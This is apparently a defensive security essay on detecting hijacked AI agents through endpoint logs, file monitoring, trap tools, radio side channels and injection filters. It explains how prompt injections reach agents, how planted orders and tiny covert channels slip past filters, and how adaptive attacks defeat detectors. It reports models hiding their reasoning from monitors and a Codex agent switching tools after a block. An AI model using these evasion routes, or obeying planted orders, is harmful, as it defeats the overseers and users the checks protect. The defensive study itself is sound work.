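A provider can also look for things that its customers can't. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes that companies place documents with hidden markers among their real files. If malware steals one and sends it to an AI service for analysis, the provider's filter recognises the marker before the model processes the text. The filter raised no false alarms in the tests, and in a simulated ransomware attack it found a marked file before any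 encryption began. This method could expose model-directed malware that sorts through stolen files. It would do little against CLOSEDQUORUM if the implant requests only its next action, and every provider that the malware might use would have to cooperate.

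## What endpoint monitoring and agent logs can still see

If an agent runs on one of the company's own machines, EDR software can also record what it does there, and the agent's own logs may hold the requests it received. Suppose an attacker has hijacked two agents at the accountant's company, the one that sorts mail and a coding agent on a programmer's laptop. Some of the signals that would expose an implant are missing, and others appear every day on machines with healthy agents:

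| Signal | Against an implant | Against a hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar program file | Useful, unless the implant runs only in memory | Lost: the owner installed the agent |
| Code injected into another program | Useful, with false alarms from browsers | Lost: the agent needs no injected code |
| Which program started which | Useful when an unlikely program starts a shell | Weakened: coding agents start shells all day, though a mail agent that starts one would still stand out |
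| Access to saved passwords | Strong evidence | Weakened: some agents read them to do ordinary jobs |
| New startup item or scheduled task | Useful, with false alarms from installers | Weakened: the agent may already run on a schedule |
| Change to an agent's memory, instructions or schedule | Does not apply | New: attackers often need to make one, but agents make them too |
| Deleted files, changed account settings, copied data | Useful | Kept: the effect is the same whoever gave the order |
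| Log of prompts and tool calls | Does not apply | New: the attacker's order may be in it |

These marks are judgments based on the documented cases, as the network ones were. Defenders have had little official guidance to check them against. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, links attackers' techniques to the files, processes and other "artifacts" they affect. In August 2026 it listed no artifacts for AI Agent, the technique that covers hijacked agents, or for Local AI Agent, which covers agents running on the victim's own machine. The entries are empty because nobody has written the lists yet, and hijacked agents can still leave plenty of evidence.

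The effects of an order are the most dependable evidence, but they don't always happen on the machine. If the mail agent forwards 40 invoices to a stranger, EDR may record only an ordinary connection to the mail service. The forwarded messages would appear in the mail service's log, so the defender needs that log too.

### Ordinary work that sets off alarms

The weakened signals are a problem because uncompromised agents already trigger the rules that defenders wrote for intruders. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examines a week of records from June 2026 from Windows machines where coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered rules in the company's endpoint software. Of the hits on rules that block an action, counted by machine, 56.2% were on rules against stealing credentials and 28.8% on rules against running suspicious code. Of the hits on rules that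 only record an action, 34% were for command and control.

The credential rule with the most hits fires when a program decrypts login data saved in a browser. In one example, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular set of add-on skills, and the browser-control skill decrypted the data as part of its work. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but a password thief would also decrypt this data.

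In another case, Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website using a built-in Windows tool that intruders often misuse, and the endpoint software blocked the attempt. Codex tried variations for about ten minutes, then switched to a second tool that intruders also often misuse, and the software blocked that too. Analysts used to treat this kind of persistence as a sign that a person was at the keyboard, since a simple script would have stopped at the first failure.

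These percentages are shares of the alarms, so they don't show how often a typical agent causes one. The data also cover only a week, and Sophos could not always tell whether an action was harmless. For example, Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder, but the records did not include the script's contents.

A company could reduce the noise by exempting its approved agents from these rules, but a hijacked agent would then have the same exemption. Sophos recommends adjusting some rules to recognise known agent behavior and leaving others unchanged, such as those that detect the decryption of browser passwords, which is risky whoever does it. It had already narrowed a rule written more than five years earlier to catch disguised PowerShell commands, after agents began writing commands in a similar style.

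Research that BeyondTrust's *Monthly Buzz* (2026) listed in April describes how attackers could build a C2 framework from agents that operate a computer's desktop, and use it to control machines while blending in with normal system behavior.

Defenders may still be able to recognise agents that attackers bring with them. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to break into several kinds of system. The agents relied on standard tools but left distinct operational traces. Such traces may help defenders detect an attacker's own agent, but they are less likely to reveal a hijacked one, because that agent's normal work already leaves traces on the victim's machines.

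### One laptop with two explanations

In a case Elastic investigated in July 2026, endpoint records showed what a shell running under Claude Code did on a developer's Mac. The shell repeatedly tried a login page until it responded, sent a username and password, and downloaded spending figures. The session also opened a tunnel that gave a program on the laptop a public web address. It then installed startup items, one of which ran every 60 seconds, to keep the tunnel running.

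Almost every step looked like part of an intrusion. The repeated requests resembled a beacon, the tunnel let outsiders reach the laptop without a firewall change, and the startup items would have survived a restart. Claude Code was also running with options that reduced how often it had to ask for permission. But a developer who wanted to check a private dashboard from another computer might have asked for exactly this, and Elastic left both explanations open.

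The records showed the effects clearly, and several of the company's detection rules fired, including one for an AI tool that sets up persistence, but no single rule covered the whole sequence. The record of which program started which became less helpful over time, because a second tunnel program first ran under a shell, but later activity appeared under the part of macOS that launches background services. An analyst who looked only at the later activity would have seen no connection to a coding agent.

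Elastic advises analysts to keep treating tunnels, exposed passwords and new startup items as serious, and not to close an alert just because a trusted agent is involved. This seems right, since such activity may be harmful even if the developer asked for it. In a separate case, a Cursor session tried to copy decrypted passwords from a Mac's keychain, and endpoint controls blocked it without anyone having to decide who had given the order.

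### Watching the files that hold an agent's instructions

File integrity monitoring can reveal an attacker's standing instructions if they are saved in a local file. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and stores it. It later recomputes the hash, and a different result means the contents have changed.

Before setting this up, a company has to know which agents it has and where they keep their files. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) describes a tool that searches a machine for active agents and their stored data. Authorised testers can use it to find information that would help an attack, and defenders can use it to inventory agents and their data and set alerts on the same locations. Alerts on file reads are useful too, because an intruder may read an agent's stored data before changing anything.

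The difficulty is that agents write to many of these files themselves. Suppose each of the company's 200 OpenClaw agents saves five notes a day to its memory, while its owner changes its heartbeat file about once a month. Monitoring every file would produce this many alerts a day:

200 × 5 + 200 ÷ 30 ≈ 1,007

Only about seven of them would concern heartbeat files. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might review every change to standing instructions and accept that it can't do the same for memory. McCauley and colleagues' attack on OpenClaw changed the heartbeat file, so it would have been among those few changes, while an attack that planted its instructions in memory would have been one of a thousand routine changes.

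Detection also depends on whether the software records every write or only changes in content. Zenity Labs' scheduled task rewrote `SOUL.md` every two minutes, or 720 times a day. A monitor that recorded every write would have made this obvious. One that compared hashes would have reported only the first change, as long as each rewrite restored the same text.

Knowing which program changed a file doesn't reliably show whether the change was malicious. Two days before the tunnel appeared on the developer's Mac, a general-purpose command-line program wrote to Claude Code's memory file. This looked odd because Claude Code normally writes to that file directly, but Elastic notes that the agent may have updated its own memory by running the command. A hijacked agent can also save an attacker's note using its normal method, in which case the log shows the expected program. Someone therefore has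 to read the new lines and check where they came from.

File monitoring cannot detect some instructions. Embrace The Red points out that agents can now store lasting information in databases as well as in memory and identity files. A busy database changes constantly, so a change in the file's hash would reveal almost nothing. ZombAI's instructions were stored in OpenAI's cloud and those in Darktrace's test were stored in Anthropic's, so software on the customer's laptop could not have checked them.

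### Joining the request to its effect

On the developer's Mac, the missing evidence was who had asked for the tunnel. A log of the agent's prompts might have answered that, but it would not have been enough without the endpoint records. Suppose the accountant asks the mail agent to summarise the week's invoices. The agent opens a web page that contains an attacker's order, searches the mailbox for bank details and uploads a file. The two kinds of log record different parts of this:

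| Event | Prompt and tool log | Operating system log |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's request | The full text | Nothing |
| The attacker's order | Text returned by the browsing tool | A connection to a website |
| The mailbox search | The search terms | A connection to the mail service |
| The upload | The tool call, if the agent used a logged tool | The program, file and destination |

The operating system's log shows the agent opening files and websites, which is also what it does in normal use. The prompt log contains the attacker's instruction, but it may not show what a script did after the agent started it. Together, the logs show a request for a summary, then text from an unfamiliar web page, then an upload.

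*AgentSight* (2025) presents a tool that uses a correlation engine to automatically link an agent's exchanges with its model to the agent's effects on the system. Its method, called boundary tracing, observes the agent where its activity crosses into the network and into the kernel, the core of the operating system. The tool uses eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, so nobody has to modify the agent.

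This approach suits a company with several kinds of agent, because they all have to use the network and the kernel to affect anything outside themselves. Linking the two streams is harder when an effect comes long after the request. If a hijacked agent creates a scheduled task on Monday and the task runs on Thursday, the tool has to keep a record of which conversation produced it. Even a correct link shows only that the order caused the upload, so a person or another program still has to judge whether the accountant wanted it.

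Companies can also get logs from the agent's maker. According to The Hacker News' *Securing Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's Compliance API gives customers transcripts of Claude Code sessions, but it doesn't cover the agent's local configuration, its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) or activity with other companies' models. An attacker who changed the configuration might therefore leave evidence in a file on the laptop but not in the transcript.

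Pluto Security found a different gap in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that can operate a computer. After a user deleted a session, records of the smaller agents Cowork had started stayed on the disk, including complete histories of their tool calls. An investigator could learn a lot from these records, but any other account on the machine could read them too. The logs also did not show whether a task sent remotely came from a phone or a desktop computer, so a company that found a malicious order in them might be unable to tell which device had sent it.

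Each order in a C2 channel may seem harmless by itself, so it also helps to look at many requests together. Anthropic began a public test of a service for this in November 2026. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a way for customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep to find misuse of Claude spread across many requests. The conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. Searching for misuse differs somewhat from searching for a hijacked agent, whose individual requests may all be ones the company normally allows.

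Some logs include the model's visible reasoning, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer. This text could help expose an attack, for example if the model wrote that a web page had told it to upload a file. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A reasoning log with nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence that an agent hasn't been compromised. Tool calls are harder to leave out, because an agent can't search the mailbox without requesting the search.

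### Traps that a healthy agent should not touch

All these logs need interpretation. Another approach is to give the agent something that it has no legitimate reason to use and raise an alarm if it does. Rassul and Rashid (2026), in *AgentShield*, tested this with three layers of checks on an agent's tool calls:

- Three fake tools appear in the agent's list of tools, with names that suggest stealing data or taking control of the system. They do nothing except return an error.
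- Five fake credentials, including a password and an API key, sit where the agent might find them. An alarm sounds if one appears in a tool call.
- A list of approved values limits where the agent can send things, for example to known bank accounts and email domains. This layer is an ordinary allowlist and involves no deception.

The researchers wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish. In the main test, they placed 128 of these in the data that an agent read in each of four simulated settings, which gave 512 runs for each of four models. They used the other 48 in a separate test of the defence against attackers who knew about it.

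| Model | Runs that raised an alarm | Successful attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 117 of 129 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 125 of 125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | Too few successes to estimate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | Too few successes to estimate |

The models ignored most of the attacks, which left nothing to detect, so the low figures in the middle column are not necessarily failures. The much higher figures in the last column conflict with another part of the paper. In tests without a defence, also over 512 runs per model, Rassul and Rashid recorded no successful attacks on GPT-5-mini and about 51 (10%) on GPT-4o-mini. The main results would imply success rates of about 24% and 25%. Until someone reconciles these figures, the detection rates of 91% and 100% deserve little weight.

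With GPT-4o-mini, the fake tools caught something in only 15 runs, compared with 120 for the list of approved values. With Llama, the fake tools caught nothing. The fake credentials never triggered in the standard tests because the simulated agents didn't browse the files where credentials would normally be.

GPT-4o-mini ran 97 ordinary tasks five times each, and none of the 485 runs raised a false alarm. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.79%. The company's 200 agents wake a total of 9,600 times a day, so if each wake-up were like one test run, that rate would mean about 76 false alarms a day. The fake tools should cause very few of these. The approved list is more likely to cause them, because a real company gets new suppliers and would have to keep adding them to the list.

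In the test against informed attackers, the system detected all 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. It missed 5 of 17 on Llama and 2 of 24 on DeepSeek-V3, and no attacks succeeded on GPT-5-mini. Some prompts warned the agent that a particular tool was a trap, but agents still called the fake tools 87 times.

Because the checks apply to actions, they don't depend on a classifier understanding the language of the attack. GPT-4o-mini set off alarms in 45.3% of the English runs and 34.4% of the Kurdish ones, and the differences were smaller on the other models. Part of GPT-4o-mini's gap may be because it followed Kurdish instructions less often.

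Rassul and Rashid tested single planted instructions and assumed that the attacker could not change the agent's system prompt, which the OpenClaw attacks did. A continuing channel might actually be easier to catch, because each new order gives the agent another chance to touch a trap. If every order had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one alarm in 20 orders would be:

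1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The orders probably wouldn't be independent, though. An attacker who only asks for things the agent normally does, with approved tools and recipients, could send all 20 without raising an alarm. The researchers acknowledge that their system can't detect such orders.

### Measuring the machine from outside

An attacker with full control of a machine may be able to switch off its monitoring, including eBPF tools, or change its logs. *ClawGuard* (Gan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore monitors the computer from outside, using the weak radio signals that its processor and memory give off as they work. These signals vary with the task. For example, compressing a log file produces a different pattern from analysing a database.

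The researchers placed two radio receivers about 2 cm from a laptop running OpenClaw. They recorded 16 ordinary agent tasks and 22 malicious ones, split the recordings into half-second windows, and trained a classifier to recognise malicious activity in each window. They then combined the window results to classify each recording. The equipment costs about $1,500.

In the main test, the system detected all 1,650 malicious recordings and wrongly flagged 1.16% of 10,150 normal ones, or about 118. But one of the radio frequencies partly reflected how the laptop adjusted its processor's speed, so the result may depend on that machine's settings. When the researchers chose new frequencies by measurement and made new recordings, the system detected 90.3% of the malicious recordings and wrongly flagged 30% of the recordings that contained only background activity. At that rate, an agent that wakes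 48 times a day could cause about 14 false alarms.

The second test is the better guide, as Gan and colleagues suggest, but its results cover only 14 of the 22 malicious tasks, and the new recordings included no ordinary agent tasks for comparison. To find the active part of each recording, the researchers used OpenClaw's own event records, which a defender could not trust on a compromised machine. They describe the work as a feasibility study on a single device and say that the method does not yet transfer well to other devices or days without recalibration.

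The system also needs examples of malicious tasks to learn from. Detectors trained only on normal activity did little better than chance, because many attacks resembled ordinary work. Even ordinary tasks were hard to tell apart, and a classifier choosing among all 16 reached an average F1 score of only 0.146.

The physical signal may not differ usefully when a mail agent is hijacked, because sending the supplier list to the attacker takes almost the same computation as sending it to the accountant. The address would be different, but the receivers can't read it.

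## What filters that read the text catch and miss

A semantic egress filter sits in the path of an agent's traffic and judges outgoing text by its meaning, usually with a language model or a classifier. When the mail agent uploads the supplier list, a test of timing or size may not flag the upload, but a filter that reads the text can detect 40 bank account numbers being sent to a stranger.

### Inside a working filter

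*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway at PayPal that connects more than 12,000 developers and hundreds of business applications to language models from several companies. For uses that involve sensitive data, the gateway checks each request before sending it to an outside AI company.

A filter can only check text it can read. An employee's program connects to the gateway instead of the AI company, so the TLS encryption ends at the gateway, and the gateway can read the request. The gateway waits for the whole request to arrive before deciding what to do with it, which helps a filter because a card number could be split across two fragments. Filters may also have to unpack attachments and compressed files, and they can't check any file they can't open.

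The gateway then applies two kinds of test. Pattern rules match data with a fixed form, such as card numbers. A detection model that PayPal hosts itself uses the context, since the same date may be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a more flexible filter for coding agents. A company defines its own categories of sensitive information in a policy file, and the model applies them without retraining.

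If PayPal's filter finds something, it can block the request, mask the sensitive parts or replace them with realistic substitutes. If the check can't finish, the gateway doesn't send the request. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of warning the user and asking for confirmation. This suits an employee typing a prompt, but an agent on a scheduled overnight run has nobody to ask, so the filter must either let the message through or stop the job.

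The substitutes keep real values from the AI company, but they may do little against an attacker who controls the agent, because the gateway puts the real values back into the model's reply. If the reply includes an instruction to upload the supplier list, the agent receives that instruction with the real account numbers in it.

A company also has to make sure that traffic goes through the filter. Programs that use PayPal's gateway never hold an AI company's key, because the gateway supplies it. But malware can bring its own key, as SesameOp did, so the firewall would have to block direct connections to AI services.

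### Orders arrive from the other direction

When the hijacked mail agent opens the attacker's page, its request contains little more than the page's address, and the attacker's order comes back in the reply. A filter on outgoing web traffic can therefore read the request and the results the agent sends afterwards, but not the order.

A gateway in front of a cloud model is another place to catch the order, because the agent has to send the page's text to its model. The order leaves the company inside a long request that also contains the accountant's task and the agent's earlier steps. A filter like PayPal's would receive it in readable form but miss it, because that filter looks for personal and payment data, and a sentence asking for a list of suppliers contains neither. To catch the order, the company needs an injection detector, which looks for text that tries to give the agent instructions.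 The company can put the detector between the agent's tools and its model, so that it checks every page, email and file before the model receives them.

The model's reply, which contains its decision to act on the order, also passes through the gateway. By default, PayPal's gateway forwards streamed replies without holding them for its outside checks, because users would notice the delay. To stop the upload at this point, a company would have to accept slower replies.

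### Secrets, personal data and business text

A filter works best when it already knows which information must not leave. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tests a guard whose main rule is to block the agent from posting a particular secret anywhere except one trusted server. The secret never leaked past the guard in plain text, but the paper notes that this is true by definition, because the guard blocks exactly what the researchers count as a leak.

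The rule also depends on the filter recognising the secret. In Check Point Research's relay test, some assistants tried to block openly sensitive data but did not stop data they couldn't read.

Most companies have no complete list of their secrets, so their filters have to recognise sensitive data by its form or context. *PolicyGuard* notes that pattern rules can't distinguish a live access key from an example in a manual, but language models can use the surrounding text. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of leaked information in preprint archives, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models on a labelled data set. The five best models each found at least 49 of 50 credentials, with no more than three false alarms. They also found at least 42 of 44 pieces of personal information, but with 10 to 21 false alarms. Running one of these models over 100,000 articles would cost an estimated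 $47 to $2,016, so a company could afford to check a lot of text this way.

Business text is harder, because nothing in the form of a project's name shows that the project is confidential. Desai and colleagues compared their filter with pattern rules alone on small artificial data sets:

| Data set | Filter | Sensitive prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | SafeGPT | 70.0% | 0% |
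| Personal data | Pattern rules | 66.7% | 0% |
| Business scenarios | SafeGPT | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Business scenarios | Pattern rules | 68.2% | 50.0% |

The percentages for business scenarios work out to 22 sensitive prompts and 28 harmless ones. Each filter caught 15 of the 22 sensitive prompts. SafeGPT wrongly flagged 22 of the 28 harmless ones, compared with 14 for the pattern rules, so the parts meant to understand context added eight false alarms and caught no more leaks. The detailed results don't support the much better figures in the paper's introduction, which include 87% of sensitive prompts caught. The combined figure is about 80%, even with a third data set on which SafeGPT scored perfectly.

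Even a correct alarm doesn't show why the data left. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a joint study by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes, gave three agents 12 realistic tasks with no attacker present. None of the agents completed every task correctly and safely. They often finished a job while opening data they didn't need or telling the wrong people about it. An alarm about the supplier list might therefore mean only that the mail agent made a mistake.

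### Injection detectors on an agent's own traffic

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen injection detectors on three sets of the kind of text that agents read. Two sets came from simulated agents, which handle office, travel, banking and chat tasks in AgentDojo and serve the customers of a retailer and an airline in τ-bench. For each task in these two sets, Liu replayed the correct tool calls in order and recorded what the tools returned as text known to be harmless. Liu also replayed the calls with planted instructions to produce hostile examples. The third set, BIPIA, has instructions planted in emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

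Liu also gave two general-purpose models the user's request and asked whether each tool's output tried to make the agent do something else. The table shows how many planted instructions some of these methods caught when Liu set each one to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless text:

| Method | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
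| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, given the user's request | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A company that chose a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, which missed almost everything in AgentDojo. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA examples, though none of the instructions in the main test. Liu found no overlap between Horizon-Labs' training data and any of the three sets. But its makers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool results, the same form that attacks take in the two agent sets.

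Training PIGuard on an attack's wording did little to help it catch that attack in a tool's output. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than as parts of a tool's output. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that contained one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs that contained one of the other nine.

At their default settings, the detectors' false positive rates on ordinary tool outputs ranged from zero to over 90%. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a message confirming a password change, and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. A single false alarm can spoil a task, so even a low rate adds up. If an agent reads 20 outputs during a task, and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

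1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Many of AgentDojo's attacks address the model directly and openly tell it what to do, which probably helps detectors catch them. Requests for harmless, unrelated tasks were much harder to catch. In BIPIA, PIGuard caught 93% of these requests, Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, and no other method caught more than 20%.

If an agent has a narrow job, a filter can treat off-topic requests as suspicious. *PVDetector* (2026) looks for requests that violate the policy of an agent with a specific purpose. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), about a system that Uber uses, reports separate detection rates for hostile messages and for messages outside an agent's domain. Such a filter on the invoice agent would catch a request for a poem but would probably miss a request for suppliers' bank details.

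### When attackers adapt

All of Liu's attacks came from published collections, and an attacker who studied a particular detector would probably do better. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences, four of them injection detectors, with software that repeatedly revised its attempts. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The software succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard.

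Many of the successful messages did not look hostile, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag a lot of ordinary text. Combining several detectors did not solve the problem.

The attacking software in the test received the detector's confidence score after each attempt, an advantage that a real attacker might not have. The researchers also gave it plenty of computing power, because they were testing whether a defence could fail, not how much work that would take. They still consider detectors worth using, because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

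### Ten hostile messages in a million

Suppose a company's agents exchange 1,000,000 messages a day and 10 of them are hostile. The company's filter catches 99% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which is better than anything in Liu's main AgentDojo test. On an average day it produces:

true alarms: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. People tend to expect a much higher share because they notice the 99% and forget how rare hostile messages are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. For an alarm to have even odds of being real, the filter could raise only about 10 false alarms a day, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

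*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes a similar calculation for an imagined small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector that caught all 20 would be right in about two-thirds of its alarms. If it caught only 70% of them, that share would fall only to 58%, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson also looked at research on operators in power stations and factories, and concluded that most would have lost faith in a system by the time half its alarms were false.

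Current filters are a long way from 1 in 100,000. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured false positive rates for several filters that look for jailbreaks. The table applies some of those rates to the imaginary company and generously assumes that every filter catches 99% of hostile messages:

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2% (OpenAI Moderation) | 22,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
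| 0.6% (PromptGuard) | 6,000 | 1 in 600 |
| 0.1% (Llama Guard 4) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% (the target) | 10 | 1 in 2 |

Proving that a filter had reached the target would also be hard. A tester would need about 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. *PVDetector* set its threshold using 100 harmless queries, and Liu's set of clean AgentDojo outputs had 339.

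Test sets with equal numbers of good and bad examples make filters look more precise than they would be in use. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to separate real passwords and keys from lookalikes. The model scored an F1 of 0.985 on a test set with 1,500 of each. If half its errors were false alarms, it wrongly flagged about 22 of the 1,500 lookalikes, or 1.5%. At that rate, in a codebase with 100 real secrets and 9,900 lookalikes, it would find nearly all the secrets but raise almost 150 false alarms.

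The company could run a second, slower check on the messages that the first filter flags. To reduce 10,000 false alarms a day to 10, this check would have to clear 999 of every 1,000 legitimate messages it receives, even though they all looked suspicious enough to be flagged. The company could also let the filter block messages without human review. Nobody would have to read the alarms, but the filter would block 10,000 legitimate messages every day.

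### The same sentence from two people

Better models may reduce these error rates, but some errors don't come from misreading the text. Suppose the accountant asks the mail agent for a list of suppliers and their bank details, and an attacker writes the same sentence on a web page. The accountant is allowed to ask for this and the attacker isn't. A filter *f* that reads only the text *t* receives the same input both times, so it has to give the same score:

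f(t, written by the accountant) = f(t, written by the attacker)

When an attacker and an accountant send the same sentence, the detection rate of a filter that reads only the text equals its false positive rate for that sentence. If the filter blocks 90% of the attacker's copies, it also blocks 90% of the accountant's, however well it interprets English.

Brodt and colleagues note that an attacker may not need a jailbreak if the planted instructions ask for something the model would normally do. A C2 order to search a mailbox or summarise a folder is such a request.

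A filter can be more accurate if it has information beyond the text. Liu's two general-purpose models were given the user's request, and they caught between 54% and 78% of the planted instructions in the two agent sets. The detector Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text. When Liu labelled τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false positive rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. But this label gives only the kind of source, so an email from the accountant and an email from a stranger would get the same label because both reach the agent through the mail tool.

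Comparing an agent's actions with the user's request helps little when there is no request, as when an OpenClaw agent wakes on its heartbeat. If an attacker has edited the agent's standing instructions to include visiting a page, a filter that compares the agent's actions with those instructions will classify the visit as part of the agent's job. To catch this, the filter would need a reliable record of who wrote each line and whether that person may instruct the agent, which it can't get from the wording alone.

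### Sixteen choices

An order can also be so short that it has almost no wording to judge. Suppose the attacker and the hijacked agent have agreed in advance on 16 possible actions. Each new order only has to pick one, and the information needed to do that is:

log₂ 16 = 4 bits

Four bits is half the space computers normally use to store one English letter, and any harmless-looking choice among 16 options could carry them. A filter could interpret every word of the message correctly and still find nothing about suppliers or bank accounts.

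Lampson (1973) described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which asks how to run someone else's program on private data without letting the program pass that data to the program's owner. Even if files and messages are blocked, the owner still has to send a bill, and the program could hide information in the amount. Restricting the form of the bill might reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but eliminating it takes much stronger measures. The program could also signal by changing how heavily it uses the computer, which Lampson called a covert channel because nobody meant it to carry information.

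Complete isolation would solve the problem, but Lampson considered it impractical, and a mail agent that can't contact anything can't handle mail. As a cheaper alternative, Lampson suggested accepting some leakage and limiting how much a covert channel can carry. This limit hurts an attacker more when stealing data than when sending orders. Suppose the supplier list has 40 entries of 50 characters each, at 8 bits per character. If the agent can send out only 4 bits at a time, it needs:

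(40 × 50 × 8) ÷ 4 = 4,000 messages

At one message per heartbeat, or 48 a day, that would take about 83 days, whereas the order to steal the list would need only one message.

### What the impossibility results assume

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. The proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation its user describes, such as encryption, and that the recipient may know how to undo it when the filter does not. It also assumes that the filter must treat a disguised version of a forbidden message as forbidden.

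Under these assumptions, any message that the filter allows could be a disguised version of one that it forbids. To be consistent, the filter must therefore either allow every message or forbid every message.

The theorem covers text that a model produces, so it applies more to stolen data leaving an agent than to commands reaching it. Glukhov and colleagues don't prove an equivalent result for inputs, but they argue that judging instructions that describe a program is limited by Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can tell what every possible program will do. They acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They also note that models make mistakes when transforming text, although tools for running code can make up for this.

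*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filtering inputs. Its main theorem uses time-lock puzzles, which are cryptographic puzzles that take a set amount of computing to open. A model with enough time can open the puzzle and find harmful instructions inside, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't open it or distinguish the prompt that contains it from an innocent one.

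The proof needs the following assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles of this kind exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internal workings while in use.
- Innocent prompts are varied enough for a harmful one to hide among them.
- The model is one that the researchers designed for the proof. They show that such a model can exist, not that every model behaves this way.

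Other versions of the theorem hold for more powerful filters but assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, even those that use more computation than the model, but for a specially constructed model and definition of harm. They admit that their main example is contrived, but point out that security researchers considered a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts artificial until an attacker used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

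### Why the order has to be readable

A hijacked agent usually differs from the model in that proof because the attacker didn't build the agent. The attacker's order has to make sense to an ordinary commercial model, so a second copy of that model can usually understand it too.

The attacker could teach the agent a private code, such as the list of 16 actions, but the agent would have to store it somewhere. If the code is in the agent's memory or standing instructions, a filter that reads those files may find the whole list, even if it can't recognise any single order.

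A company could use the agent's own model as the filter. This would remove the speed difference that the main theorem of Ball and colleagues requires, but it would take roughly as much compute as running every request twice. Ball and colleagues ask how anyone would ensure that such a capable filter was itself safe. That objection is weaker here because the company is defending against a hostile web page, not a hostile model. A copy that has no tools and only answers yes or no can do less damage than the agent if the page fools it. The page may still fool it, since Nasr and colleagues found that models acting as judges are also vulnerable to adversarial text.

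The second model still could not determine whether the order's author had the right to give it. But unlike a timing test, it could record the request in words that an analyst can show to the accountant.

The theorems concern the worst case, so they show that some hostile message can get through, but not how often a real attacker would think of one. A detector that Nasr and colleagues' software could defeat might still catch much of the hostile text that Unit 42 found planted on live websites.

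Forcing an attacker to send many small messages also gives a weak filter more chances to detect the attack. Suppose a filter flags 1% of a healthy agent's messages and 2% of those from an agent leaking the supplier list 4 bits at a time. Over 4,000 messages, the healthy agent would cause about 40 alarms and the hijacked one about 80. If the errors are independent, a healthy agent's total would rarely fall outside 27 to 53, so the hijacked agent would stand out even though almost every individual alarm is useless on its own. An attacker who sent only a few short orders and extracted no data would not produce enough messages for this difference to show.

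## Controls that work without recognising the message

An attacker's order that goes undetected does little harm if the agent can't carry it out. Suppose an accountant asks a mail agent to summarise the three newest emailed invoices and send the summary to the company's bookkeeper. The agent can read email, open files and send files. One of the three emails comes from an attacker and contains an order to send the supplier list to an outside address.

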